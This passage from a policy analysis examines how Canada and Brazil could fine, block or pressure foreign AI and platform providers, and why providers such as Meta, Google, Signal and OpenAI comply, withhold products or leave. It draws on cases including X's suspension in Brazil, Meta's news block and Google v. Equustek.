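| Bill C-36, penalty | 3% of US$50 billion | US$1.5 billion per investigation |
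| Bill C-36, most serious offences | 5% of US$50 billion | US$2.5 billion |
| Bill 2338 | 2% of US$500 million, up to R$50 million | US$9–10 million per infraction |
| Marco Civil, existing law | 10% of US$500 million | US$50 million |

The Canadian penalty would be about 150 times the Brazilian one, although the company earns the same amount in both countries. Brazil's AI bill would allow smaller fines than the *Marco Civil*, the 2014 internet law. Article 12 of that law caps fines for breaches of its rules on data and communications at 10 per cent of the group's Brazilian revenue. Law 15.211 also uses 10 per cent but adds a R$50 million ceiling.

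The phrase "in Brazil" is ambiguous. Revenue in Brazil could mean what customers there pay or what the group's Brazilian companies earn. OpenAI has billed Brazilian subscribers from San Francisco, and those subscriptions count on the first reading but may not on the second. On the second reading, a provider with no Brazilian company could also claim that 2 per cent of its revenue there is zero. A developer that gives away open weights could make the same claim on either reading.

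The Canadian maximums are so high that the Commission would be unlikely to impose fines near them. It would have to consider the company's ability to pay and any benefit it gained, and a company that had exercised due diligence would owe nothing. The Constitution also limits fines. The federal Department of Justice's statement on Bill C-36 and the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms explains that a fine out of proportion to its regulatory purpose can count as a "true penal consequence", which gives the company the rights of someone accused of a crime. A US$1.5 billion penalty for one slow answer to an inspector would invite a challenge on that ground.

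Bill C-34 would also let a court fine companies that operate no regulated service. A developer that sold its model only through an API and refused an inspector's demand for test results could face a fine of C$5 million or 1.5 per cent of global revenue, whichever is greater. For the invented company, that would be US$750 million. This is the bill's most severe provision for non-operators, and probably one of the hardest to enforce against a company in California.

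### Collecting at home

A Canadian regulator with a registered debt could ask the Federal Court to seize the company's bank accounts or equipment in Canada. It could also seek garnishment of money that others owe the company. For example, if a Toronto bank pays a foreign provider every month for API access, the court can order the bank to pay the Crown instead. A provider with no Canadian office may therefore still have something to seize if it has business customers in Canada. Individual subscribers are much less useful, since garnishing a million monthly payments of 20 dollars would be impractical.

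Any assets seized to pay a fine must also belong to the company that owes it. In 2018, the Ontario Court of Appeal refused to let Ecuadorian villagers collect a judgment against Chevron Corporation from Chevron Canada, a subsidiary several levels down the group. The two were separate legal persons, and the subsidiary had done nothing wrong. Bill C-34 would base a penalty on the whole group's revenue, but that does not make every company in the group liable to pay it. Google's Canadian subsidiary could argue that it owes nothing if an American affiliate runs Gemini.

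Under article 12 of Brazil's *Marco Civil*, a foreign company's branch, office or establishment in Brazil shares liability for the company's fines. A regulator can therefore collect from a São Paulo office that only sells advertising. Bill 2338 has no such rule, so it is weaker than the older law on collection as well as on the size of fines.

### Why American courts will not collect the fine

If the company has no assets in Canada or Brazil, a regulator can't collect a fine by taking the judgment to California. American courts readily enforce many foreign money judgments, but not fines. Chief Justice John Marshall stated the rule in 1825: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." California and most other states have adopted uniform legislation on foreign money judgments that expressly excludes fines and other penalties. Canadian courts follow the same principle.

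Bill C-34 says the purpose of its penalties is "to promote compliance with this Act and not to punish". That wording helps against a Charter challenge, but it would probably not persuade a California court that the penalties aren't punitive. American courts have looked at whether a payment punishes a wrong against the public or compensates a private person, and under Bill C-34 the money would go to the Receiver General, the federal government's treasurer. Registering the debt in the Federal Court would not change the fact that it began as a penalty.

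Private claims are easier to enforce abroad. In *de Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2016), a federal appeals court in California held that a French award for disobeying a copyright order was not a fine for this purpose, because the money went to the copyright holder. Bill C-36 would let individuals sue for damages within two years of an official finding or conviction. A Canadian judgment compensating 10,000 people for misuse of their conversations might be collectable in California even if a much larger penalty for the same conduct was not. The company could still object that the Canadian court had no jurisdiction over it, and might be able to raise that objection in California even after losing on it in Ontario.

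### Google and the Canadian order

An order to do something is at least as hard to enforce abroad as an order to pay. The leading Canadian example is *Google v. Equustek*. The Ontario judge in the OpenAI case followed its lower-court rulings. Equustek, a technology company in British Columbia, accused a former distributor, Datalink, of selling a copy of its product. Datalink ignored court orders, left the province and kept selling online. Google removed hundreds of Datalink's pages from its Canadian search site, but buyers could still find other Datalink pages there or use a different version of Google. In 2014 a British Columbia judge ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from search results worldwide.

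The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order in 2017 by seven to two. Google had done nothing unlawful itself, but the majority thought its search results allowed the harm to continue and that only a worldwide order would stop it. The two dissenting judges thought the order was effectively permanent, would need continuing supervision and had not been shown to work, since Datalink could still reach customers through other search engines and links.

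Google then sued Equustek in California. Equustek did not defend the case, and in November 2017 Judge Edward Davila temporarily barred it from enforcing the Canadian order in the United States. He made the ban permanent the next month. He relied on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects internet companies from liability as publishers of other people's content. Google asked the British Columbia court to relax its order, but the judge refused in 2018. The American ruling did not show that obeying the Canadian order would break American law, since no statute required Google to list Datalink's sites.

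The Canadian order remained in force in Canada but was unenforceable in the United States. Google still had good reason to obey it, because it has offices, staff and advertising revenue in Canada. An AI company with none of these would have less reason to obey. It would also have a weaker argument from section 230, because a chatbot's answer is arguably the provider's own content. It would be more likely to rely on the First Amendment, which protects free speech against the American government. An American court might refuse to help a foreign regulator on that ground.

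### Rumble, Trump Media and the Brazilian orders

The video platform Rumble and Trump Media, which owns the social network Truth Social, asked for similar protection against Brazil. On 19 February 2025 they sued Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court in a federal court in Florida. Moraes had ordered Rumble to close the accounts of a Brazilian commentator living in the United States. The companies argued that the orders violated the First Amendment and would also harm Trump Media, because Truth Social relied on Rumble's technology.

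Six days later, Judge Mary Scriven declined to issue an emergency order, but the companies welcomed her reasoning. She found that they did not have to comply with Brazil's orders in the United States because Brazil had not served the orders through the applicable treaties. Nobody had tried to enforce them there either, so there was nothing for her to block. She did not decide whether the orders violated the First Amendment.

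The Florida court could protect Rumble's accounts and servers in the United States, but its ruling could not keep the site available in Brazil. On 21 February, two days after the companies sued, Moraes had ordered internet providers to block Rumble throughout the country because it had not named a representative and had disobeyed his orders.

### How Brazil made X comply

Moraes had already used blocking against a larger company, Elon Musk's social network X. In 2024, X refused his orders to suspend accounts that he linked to disinformation and attacks on Brazil's democracy, and it kept refusing as fines mounted.

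On 17 August, X announced that it was closing its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. The service stayed online for its millions of Brazilian users, but X now had no one in the country to answer for it legally. On 28 August, the court gave X 24 hours to name a new representative. It published the summons on X and tagged Musk's account.

Moraes also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, to secure the fines that X owed. He treated X and Starlink as a single economic group under Musk's control, although X did not own Starlink and the two companies had different investors. The Ontario court in the Chevron case had refused to treat even a parent company and its subsidiary this way.

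When X missed the deadline, Moraes ordered its suspension on 30 August. The telecommunications regulator, Anatel, passed the order to about 20,000 internet providers, and X began to go offline in Brazil that night. Anyone who reached X through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country, risked a fine of R$50,000 a day. Moraes also ordered Apple and Google to remove VPN apps from their stores, but he withdrew that instruction within hours.

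A panel of five Supreme Court judges unanimously upheld the suspension on 2 September. Starlink, an internet provider, at first refused to block X while its accounts were frozen, but complied the next day. Its Brazilian business depended on a licence from Anatel, and losing that licence would have cost far more than X's fines.

By 13 September, banks had transferred R$18.35 million from X's and Starlink's accounts to the government, and Moraes released the accounts. Five days later, many Brazilians could use X again because it had started routing traffic through Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. X said the return of access was inadvertent. Moraes imposed a further fine of R$5 million a day, and Cloudflare helped separate X's traffic so that internet providers could block it without blocking other sites.

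X named a representative on 20 September and told the court that it had suspended the disputed accounts. Moraes allowed it back on 8 October, after it paid the remaining fines. The fines totalled about R$28.6 million (a little over US$5 million), including R$300,000 for the representative who had left her post in August.

That is a small sum for Musk. Fines alone had not made X comply, and it did so only after losing its Brazilian users for more than five weeks. Its rival Bluesky gained over two million users, mostly Brazilians, in the first days of the ban. The effect of the block cannot be separated from that of the Starlink freeze, but both depended on companies operating in Brazil. The block needed internet providers that obeyed Anatel, and the freeze needed a related company with local customers and a licence.

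### A wider duty to have a representative

In June 2025, the Supreme Federal Court turned the demand it had made of X into a general rule. The case mainly concerned when platforms are liable for what their users post. Article 19 of the *Marco Civil* had made them liable only if they disobeyed a court order to remove it. The court held, by eight votes to three, that this protection was partly unconstitutional. A platform can now be liable for many kinds of illegal content after a user's complaint. For the most serious kinds, such as child sexual abuse material, it can be liable for systemic failure to prevent their spread. Liability for defamation still requires a court order.

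The ruling also requires internet application providers operating in Brazil to keep a base and a representative there. The representative must have the power to answer to courts and agencies, carry out judicial orders and pay fines. The liability rules fit chatbots poorly because a chatbot's answers are not another user's posts. The representative rule is more likely to cover chatbots, since an app that answers questions over the internet is plausibly an "internet application". If it does, the duty to keep a representative applies beyond the services that attract minors.

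Canada has nothing comparable. Bill C-34 would require a contact person for users, but that person would have no duty to accept court papers, and the bill does not require them to be in Canada.

### Grok

In January 2026, Canada and Brazil both had to respond after people used Grok, the chatbot built into X, to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images. On 15 January, Canada's privacy commissioner widened an existing investigation of X and opened another into xAI, which develops Grok. The commissioner could not fine either company. The government could have threatened to block X, but Evan Solomon, the AI minister, had said a few days earlier that Canada was not considering a ban.

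Brazil made demands more quickly. On 20 January, the data protection authority, the consumer protection secretariat and federal prosecutors jointly told X to stop Grok from producing such images. In February they judged X's answers inadequate and ordered it to act under threat of daily fines. They had an advantage because X had kept a representative in Brazil since its return in 2024.

xAI had meanwhile restricted Grok's editing of pictures of real people, but it did so under pressure from many governments at once. Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, so neither Canada nor Brazil can take all the credit. The case also affects the argument about Starlink. SpaceX acquired xAI, which already owned X, in February 2026. If Brazil froze Starlink's accounts today over a fine on Grok, Musk's companies could no longer object that the two businesses were unrelated.

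### Which laws allow suspension or blocking

A foreign company can ignore a suspension order, which requires the company itself to stop, more easily than a blocking order, which requires someone else, usually an internet provider or app store, to cut the company off.

Bill 2338 would allow the authorities to suspend the development, supply or operation of an AI system, partly or completely, temporarily or permanently, and to forbid the use of particular databases. Suspending development means little to a laboratory in California, but suspending supply could matter. The bill does not expressly provide for orders to internet providers, so if a company refused to stop, the authority would probably have to ask a court. The *Marco Civil* and Law 15.211 also allow the suspension or prohibition of a company's activities.

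Bill C-34 creates no power to suspend or block a chatbot service. A compliance order could require an operator to turn off a dangerous feature, and perhaps to withdraw the service until it was safe, but only the operator would have to obey. The bill also exempts telecommunications companies from its duties when they provide basic internet access. Fasken's account of enforcement under Bill C-36 describes notices, orders, penalties and appeals, but no blocking power. A 2021 government proposal on online harms would have let a regulator ask the Federal Court to block services that persistently refused to remove child sexual exploitation or terrorist content.

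Blocking is still possible in Canada through the courts. In 2019 the Federal Court ordered internet providers to block GoldTV, a pirate television service whose anonymous operators had ignored an earlier injunction. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the order in 2021. The Commission might ask for a similar blocking order after turning its own order into a Federal Court order, though a provider would reply that Parliament chose to leave blocking out of the bill. A judge would also find it much harder to justify blocking a popular chatbot, which has many lawful uses, than GoldTV, which had almost none.

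### What works against an AI provider

Brazil's method would work best against a consumer chatbot with its own website and app, because internet providers can block the addresses and Apple and Google can remove the app from their local stores. Determined users could get around this with a VPN, as some did with X. But a social network loses its value when most of a user's friends are gone, while a chatbot works just as well however many other people use it. More users would therefore get around a block on ChatGPT than got around the one on X, especially the programmers and students who use it most.

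API access is harder to block without leaving gaps or disrupting other software. If Anatel blocked the website but not the API, a Recife start-up could keep supplying the same model through its own app. If Anatel blocked both, the start-up's product would stop working, as would any hospital or shop software that used the model. A start-up with servers outside Brazil would be unaffected, because its requests to the provider would never pass through a Brazilian network. A cloud reseller with a copy of the model in São Paulo could also keep offering it unless the reseller received its own order.

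When a model is released as open weights, there is no service to switch off, so authorities can only block the site that hosts the file. Doing so would also cut off access to thousands of unrelated models, and it would not remove copies already downloaded. Fines are no more effective if the developer earns nothing locally.

A foreign provider is easier to pressure through its business customers and cloud partners, which have offices, licences and money in the country and are much less likely than a student to use a VPN to evade a court order. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) explains that the Senate dropped a single central authority in favour of a system that uses existing regulators, including the Central Bank and the health regulator, Anvisa. The Central Bank could act without reaching the provider directly, by telling the banks it supervises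 to stop using a model until the provider handed over its test results. Because Bill 2338 also covers distributors, Brazilian authorities could sanction a cloud reseller that continued to supply a suspended system.

Bill C-34 would use this pressure less effectively, because the Commission could issue compliance orders only to operators. It could order a bank to fix its assistant if the assistant was a regulated chatbot, but it could not order a cloud company that only hosted the model to stop hosting it. Garnishing the bank's payments to the provider would be slower and would work only once the provider owed a debt.

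This kind of pressure harms the country that uses it. The hospital that loses its diagnostic tool has done nothing wrong, and replacing the model may take months. The provider loses only what it earns there, so it has a reason to leave if a fine exceeds the value of the market. The invented company earns US$500 million a year in Canada, which is 1 per cent of its total revenue. That is enough to justify appointing a representative or changing a safety filter, but probably not retraining a model or paying a US$1.5 billion penalty, which equals three years of its Canadian revenue.

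### Free expression and proportionality

Critics of the X suspension objected that Moraes had silenced more than 20 million people to punish one company. Most of those users had nothing to do with the disputed accounts, and the ban came weeks before municipal elections. The panel answered that X could have ended the suspension at any time by obeying the orders and naming a representative, and that freedom of expression does not put a company above the courts of a country where it does business. This answer is persuasive about X's conduct but less so about the users, who had no way to make the company comply.

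The fine for using a VPN was the weakest part of the order because it threatened people who were not parties to the case and had no chance to be heard. Justice Luiz Fux supported the suspension but would have limited the penalties for individuals to those who used X to defy the court, for instance by posting prohibited material. The Supreme Court has not always favoured blocking. When a judge in Rio de Janeiro state blocked WhatsApp in 2016 for failing to hand over messages, the Supreme Court's president at the time, Ricardo Lewandowski, restored it the same day because he considered the measure disproportionate.

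A government can also threaten a company's local representative to put pressure on the company. X said it left Brazil because its representative was threatened with arrest, and its former representative was fined R$300,000. A company can reduce this risk by appointing a law firm as its representative. A rule like the one in the *Marco Civil*, which makes a company's local branch pay the company's fines, would secure the money without putting an employee's liberty or savings at risk.

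In *Equustek*, Google argued that a worldwide order could force it to break other countries' laws and would restrict speech outside Canada. The majority replied that Google could ask the British Columbia court to change the order if it had evidence of either problem, and that freedom of expression had never required anyone to help with unlawful sales. That reasoning would be harder to apply to a chatbot's answers about politics or medicine, much of which would be lawful speech in both countries, than to counterfeit networking equipment.

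Large fines can restrict speech even without blocking. MediaPolicy.ca reports the worry that the penalties in Bill C-34 would push social media companies to remove lawful posts to be safe. The equivalent for a chatbot is refusing to discuss suicide, extremism or sex at all, even with a nurse or a historian. In its Charter statement on the bill, the Department of Justice lists freedom of expression among the rights that the measures engage. The Commission would have to consider free expression when making regulations and issuing guidelines, but a provider worried about fines could still restrict more than the regulations and guidelines required.

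An order aimed at one feature avoids much of this. Brazil's agencies asked X to stop Grok from undressing people in photographs, which left the rest of Grok and X available. Bill 2338 would allow such a partial suspension, and section 81 of Bill C-34 is broad enough to allow an order switching off a single function. Either order would still need the AI provider's cooperation, because an internet company in Toronto or São Paulo can block a whole service but cannot turn off image editing within it.

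## When a provider withholds its product

Fines and blocking orders put pressure on a provider that wants to keep its local users. A provider can instead leave the market or withdraw the part of its product that a law covers. In 2023 Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada rather than pay publishers for it, and an AI company could similarly withdraw a chatbot or some of its features.

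### What a provider compares

A provider that dislikes a new rule can limit its compliance to the country that made it. Under Bill C-34, for example, OpenAI could build a Canadian version of ChatGPT that ends conversations about suicide. It could instead make the change for everyone and maintain only one version, but that may annoy users elsewhere.

A provider can also offer a reduced product by leaving out a feature, releasing it late or closing one route to the model. If OpenAI closed its Canadian app but kept selling API access, most of the duties in Bill C-34 would probably fall on the Canadian businesses that built chatbots on it. The provider can also leave the market entirely, cutting off business customers as well as consumers. Or it can stay and ignore the rule, which is tempting when it has few assets the regulator can seize.

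Five quantities affect the choice, each measured over a year:

- **Local profit (P)** is what the provider earns in the country after the cost of serving it.
- **The value of users and data (V)** is what they are worth beyond that profit, for instance as feedback for improving the model or as customers whom a rival doesn't get.
- **Compliance cost (C)** covers engineering, staff, payments the law requires, and any custom lost because the product is worse.
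- **Precedent cost (D)** is the chance that other countries copy the rule because the provider accepted it, multiplied by what that would cost.
- **The expected penalty (E)** is the chance of punishment multiplied by what the provider would actually lose, including business lost to a block.

If leaving is worth zero, complying is worth P + V − C − D, and ignoring the rule is worth P + V − E. Leaving pays when both results are negative:

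P + V < C + D, and P + V < E

A provider will withdraw entirely only if neither its full product nor a reduced version is worth keeping on the market. A high maximum fine therefore cannot drive out a provider that can comply cheaply.

In this example, the invented company has US$500 million of revenue in Canada, of which US$100 million is profit. Its Canadian users and their data are worth another US$50 million. Canada then requires a new safety feature. All numbers in the table are invented and are in millions of US dollars a year.

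| Choice | Profit and value kept | Compliance cost | Precedent cost | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply in Canada | 150 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 80 |
| Comply worldwide | 150 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Offer a reduced product | 75 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Ignore the rule | 150 | 0 | 0 | 200 | −50 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The company complies in Canada. If the Canadian version cost twice as much, complying would be worth only US$40 million, and the company would offer the reduced product rather than comply or leave. The expected penalty of US$200 million represents a one-in-five chance of losing US$1 billion. If Canada could collect only a quarter of that, ignoring the rule would be worth US$100 million and would become the best choice.

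Suppose instead that Canada requires a payment of US$40 million a year that the company cannot avoid by changing its product. The Canadian cost is the same as before, but similar payments in the rest of the world would cost US$2 billion. If the company sees a 10 per cent chance that other countries will follow, its precedent cost is US$200 million, complying is worth minus US$90 million, and it leaves. At a 5 per cent chance, complying is worth US$10 million and it stays. The decision depends on the company's guess about other governments, which Canadian officials cannot see or check.

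The model leaves out some factors. A company that leaves may still be liable for what it has already done, as Clearview found, and its departure may worry customers in other countries. A company also loses much less by threatening to leave than by leaving, so a government should expect more threats than departures.

### Meta and Google under the Online News Act

Canada's Online News Act became law on 22 June 2023. It requires the largest platforms to negotiate payments to Canadian news businesses whose content they make available. Meta began removing news on 1 August, before the Act took effect. Thanthong-Knight reported in *Meta starts blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada* (2023) that people in Canada would no longer be able to see or share content from Canadian or foreign news outlets, but that users elsewhere would be unaffected. Meta reduced its product in Canada rather than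 leaving the country, since Facebook and Instagram otherwise stayed open there.

Meta's Canadian policy head, Rachel Curran, said the Act rests on the false premise that Meta benefits unfairly from news. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman quoted by Daily Hive, said that removing news was the only way the company could "reasonably comply". Meta also said that news links made up less than 3 per cent of what users saw in their feeds, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta blocks news in Canada in response to new law* (2023). If that is right, Meta lost little by removing them.

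Meta was probably more concerned about precedent than about the money it would owe in Canada. Federal officials estimated in 2023 that Meta would owe about C$62 million a year, a tiny sum for a company that made US$39 billion in profit that year. Meta also had reason to think that blocking news could change the law, because in 2021 Facebook had blocked news in Australia over similar legislation and restored it after the government amended the law, as GZERO Media's *Meta makes good on news blackout threat* recounts.

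To make the block more expensive for Meta, the federal and Quebec governments and the media company Quebecor said in July 2023 that they were suspending their advertising on its platforms. Meta went ahead with the block anyway. It does not seem to have lost its audience as a result, since 60 per cent of Canadians use Facebook and nearly 40 per cent use Instagram, according to figures cited by Policy Options (2026).

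Google also threatened to remove news but settled. The government announced the agreement in late 2023 and wrote regulations that let a platform pay one collective instead of bargaining with each publisher. On 28 October 2024 the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, the CRTC (2024), exempted Google's search engine from mandatory bargaining for five years. In return, Google pays C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, to the Canadian Journalism Collective, which divides the money among news businesses. More than 600 of them, with 1,435 outlets, had responded to Google's call for applicants.

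The model may explain why the two companies behaved differently under the same law. People go to a search engine to find things, including news, so removing news would have damaged Google's main product more than it damaged Instagram. The settlement also replaced an open-ended liability, which officials had estimated at about C$172 million a year, with a fixed contribution to a fund. That was a less dangerous precedent for Google than paying for every link.

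Canadian publishers received money from Google, but some recipients told an auditor that they "made more money before the removal of news" from some social media (Geist, 2026, *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*). Geist argues that Ottawa has largely given up on making platforms pay and is using public money instead, with about C$1.5 billion for culture and news in the 2026 budget.

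The block has now lasted more than three years, and the government's position has been unclear. In January 2026 it had "no intention" of changing the Act, according to Osman and Patriquin's *Ottawa won't change Online News Act, despite U.S. objections* (2026). In November, Politico reported that the government and Meta had nearly reached a deal before Canada's trade talks with the United States collapsed in August. Meta would have restored news, sought commercial deals with publishers and funded two jobs at the collective in return for an exemption from the Act, according to BNN Bloomberg's summary in *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026). Marc Miller, the minister responsible, would not discuss the talks.

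The report relies on one unnamed official, but a deal on those terms would give Meta most of what it has wanted since 2023. In a letter of 2 December, *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), Unifor's president urged Miller to reject such a deal unless Meta paid fair compensation. She said anything below Google's C$100 million would be a step backwards.

MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026) predicts that Meta will license articles for its AI products from outlets it chooses, leaving the others with nothing. The House heritage committee has recommended that the government consider updating the Online News Act to address AI's effect on news media. If Parliament made chatbot providers pay for news, a provider could respond as Meta did to the Act, by excluding Canadian outlets from its chatbot's answers. The provider would lose little, but Canadians who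 asked about an election would get answers without Canadian reporting.

### Meta's AI tools in Brazil

Brazil's best-known case began on 26 June 2024, when a change to Meta's privacy policy let the company train AI on Brazilians' public posts. Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* describes how the data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta on 2 July to stop immediately. The ANPD found signs that Meta lacked a proper legal basis, had told users too little and was putting children at risk. It also found "excessive and unjustified obstacles" to opting out, according to Fortune (2024).

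Meta had more than 102 million active users in Brazil and faced fines of R$50,000 a day if it disobeyed the ANPD, according to CDO Magazine's *Brazil Bans Meta from Processing User Data for AI Training*. A full year of fines would have come to about R$18 million, or a little over US$3 million. The fines alone can hardly explain Meta's response, although the ANPD could have imposed heavier sanctions later.

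Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. On 10 July the authority upheld its order but gave Meta more time to show that it had complied. Notebookcheck reports that Meta then suspended generative AI features already available in Brazil, saying it would do so while it answered the ANPD's questions.

The ANPD's order covered the training and the new privacy policy, not the features. The ANPD's action is the documented reason for the suspension, but Meta itself chose to suspend the features. It may have been acting cautiously, if the features used personal data in ways that the ANPD might also question, or it may equally have wanted to show Brazilians what they stood to lose. Meta's public explanation is consistent with both motives.

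The dispute ended quickly. On 30 August the ANPD lifted its order after approving a compliance plan, under which Meta would notify Facebook and Instagram users, explain the training more clearly and tell people they could object (Digital Policy Alert). Meta began sending the notices on 3 September and launched its AI assistant in Brazil in October.

Meta could train on the posts of Brazilians who did not object, and Brazilians got a clearer way to refuse. The model would predict this compromise, because notices take little effort and Brazil is valuable to Meta. Brazil has more WhatsApp users than any country except India, and weeks before the order Meta had launched an AI advertising tool for businesses on WhatsApp at an event in São Paulo, according to PhoneArena's *Meta halts AI tools in this country*.

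### Why Bard and Claude came late to Canada

Google opened Bard, its first public chatbot, to people in the United States and Britain in March 2023. In May it extended Bard to about 180 countries and territories, but not to Canada. It added the European Union and Brazil in July, and Canada in February 2024, when it renamed the chatbot Gemini. Anthropic opened its Claude website to Americans and Britons in July 2023, to Canadians in June 2024 and to Brazilians that August.

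Canadian regulation is a possible but unproven reason that companies withheld chatbots from Canada, and some of the timing fits. Google settled its dispute over news in late 2023 and released its chatbot in Canada about two months later. Canada's privacy regulators had also been investigating ChatGPT since the spring of 2023, which may have made other companies cautious.

But this is an inference, and there is evidence against it. OpenAI offered ChatGPT in Canada throughout the investigation, and AIDA was still only a bill. Google's Canadian release coincided with its worldwide relaunch of the product as Gemini. Anthropic, which had no dispute over news links, made Canadians wait longer than Google did. It launched Claude in the European Union a month before Canada and almost three months before Brazil, although the EU had by far the strictest AI legislation of the three. Limited computing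 capacity, a small legal team or priorities could explain the order of its launches about as well as regulation does.

### Signal's warning

Bill C-22, the Lawful Access Act, would make communications companies keep certain user data and would give police more power to obtain it. In May 2026 Signal, the non-profit that runs an encrypted messaging app, said it "would rather pull out of the country" than break its privacy promises, according to iPhone in Canada's *Signal to Ottawa* (2026).

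Udbhav Tiwari, a Signal vice-president, repeated the warning to senators and other lawmakers in October. According to *Signal VP reminds lawmakers the secure messaging app won't comply* (2026), he objected that the government could order Signal to hand over encryption keys, collect and store metadata (records such as who contacted whom, and when) for six months, or change its software to gather more information. *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026) reports Public Safety Canada's reply that the bill does not require "backdoors" and that a company could refuse a demand that would create a systemic vulnerability. *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part III* (Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt, 2026) emphasises the limits of that safeguard.

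The bill passed the House of Commons on 18 June and was still before a Senate committee in mid-November, so Signal has not yet had to act on its warning. Its threat is unusually credible because, as a non-profit, it has no Canadian profit to protect. Complying in Canada would also harm Signal nearly as much as complying worldwide, because when a user in Calgary messages a friend in Berlin, weaker encryption on the Calgary phone exposes both of them.

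However, Signal might leave Canada without switching off its service. Tiwari said Signal has never deliberately cut off a country. It refused to comply with orders from countries such as Russia and China, which then told their internet providers to restrict it. He expected much the same in Canada. In the model's terms, Signal would stay and ignore the law until Canada blocked it.

Other companies have objected too. *The Lawful Access Two-Headed Surveillance Monster* (Geist, 2026) reports that Windscribe, a Toronto-based VPN provider, said it would move its headquarters out of Canada. Geist also argues that by dismissing such warnings, the government is repeating the mistake it made with the Online News Act. The comparison is fair in that such threats can be credible, since Meta carried out its threat. But a chatbot provider can usually give Canadian accounts different safety settings without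 affecting users elsewhere. Its position would be closer to Signal's if Canada tried to dictate how it trained a model that it uses worldwide.

The table separates what the companies or regulators have documented from what observers have to infer.

| Case | What the provider withheld | Role of regulation | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta in Canada, from August 2023 | News on Facebook and Instagram | Documented | Still withheld |
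| Google in Canada, 2023 | Nothing, after threatening to remove news | Documented | Pays C$100 million a year |
| Meta in Brazil, July 2024 | Generative AI features | Documented, though the order did not cover the features | Order lifted in August 2024; AI assistant launched in October |
| Google's Bard in Canada | The chatbot, for about nine months after its wide release | Inferred | Available since February 2024 |
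| Anthropic's Claude in Canada | The chatbot, for about eleven months after its US release | Inferred | Available since June 2024 |
| Signal in Canada, 2026 | Nothing so far | Documented in Signal's warning | Bill C-22 still before the Senate |

Only Meta, in Brazil, withdrew AI features that people were already using, and it did so in response to an order under a general privacy law. None of the cases shows how a chatbot provider would respond to a law written for AI.

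### OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people and wounded dozens more in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for violating its policy on violence but had not told the police. No Canadian law on chatbots let the government order changes, so ministers summoned the company.

OpenAI executives met them on 24 February. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said afterwards that he was disappointed that the company had brought no substantial new safety measures, as Bloomberg Government's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) reports. Two days later OpenAI sent him a letter with several commitments. Its author, the company's vice-president for global policy, O’Leary (2026), wrote that OpenAI would:

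- work with the Canadian government and experts to strengthen its criteria for referring users to the police;
- set up direct contacts with Canadian law enforcement;
- direct users in distress to help in their own country or region;
- get better at detecting banned users who open new accounts, as the suspect had done.

The letter also said that OpenAI had relaxed its referral criteria over the previous months, and that under the new ones it would have reported the account it banned in 2025. But Solomon complained that the letter had no detailed plan for carrying out the commitments (Global News).

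Solomon spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 4 March. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, Solomon said Altman had agreed to a direct contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and to a review of previously flagged cases under the new criteria. OpenAI would also report on its systems for finding high-risk users, and Solomon would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine them. OpenAI confirmed that it was strengthening its criteria but did not specifically confirm the review of old cases.

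The difference between the two accounts shows the weakness of an agreement without a statute. If OpenAI never reviewed the old cases, Solomon could complain but not fine it. OpenAI had also begun changing its criteria before the shooting, so Ottawa cannot take credit for everything in the letter.

Even so, the pressure got results within three weeks of the shooting, months before Bill C-34 was introduced. The bill would not require operators to alert the police, so OpenAI's promises go further on that point. Geist told BetaKit that a lower, compulsory threshold for reporting to police could harm users' privacy, and compared it to making Google monitor people's email.

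The model helps explain why OpenAI agreed. Providing a police contact and a list of local crisis lines required little of OpenAI, and refusing after a massacre would have been terrible publicity. Solomon had also said that "all options are on the table", so OpenAI could expect a refusal to lead to a harsher law. It also had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the government. *OpenAI Has Shown It Cannot Be Trusted. Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes the company as apparently the most aggressive of those seeking a share of C$2 billion in federal AI money.

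### Can a provider afford to lose Canada or Brazil?

Those who think smaller markets are expendable can cite their small share of users. If about ten million Canadians use ChatGPT, they are a little over 1 per cent of its users. A provider that gave them up would lose less than it might gain from a few months of ordinary growth elsewhere. Building a Canadian version would also take engineers' time away from the main product. Above all, a company that expects larger countries to copy a rule has reason to resist it first in a small country, where it has less to lose.

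Brazil is one of ChatGPT's largest markets, so it is harder to give up. But a large user base gives a government leverage only if the provider would have to lose those users. Meta stopped showing news in Canada and kept its users there. A chatbot provider could likewise keep its Brazilian users while withholding voice conversations or image editing, as companies have done with some features in the EU.

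Business customers make even a partial withdrawal more expensive for a provider. A Toronto bank that has built its assistant on a provider's API has tested the assistant, trained its staff and perhaps signed a contract for several years. If the provider cut the bank off over a dispute with Ottawa, banks in other countries would notice and might add a second supplier. Public contracts have a similar effect, because a government can refuse to buy from a company that has stopped serving its citizens. Ottawa would lose much of this leverage if its own departments came to depend on one provider.

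The credibility of a provider's threat to withdraw may depend most on its rivals, because each provider that leaves makes the market more valuable to those that stay. If OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Canada over a safety rule, many of its users would switch to Gemini within a day, so the threat wouldn't make much sense unless OpenAI expected Google to leave too. The threat is more credible when every provider fears the same precedent, as all of them might with a duty to pay for training data.

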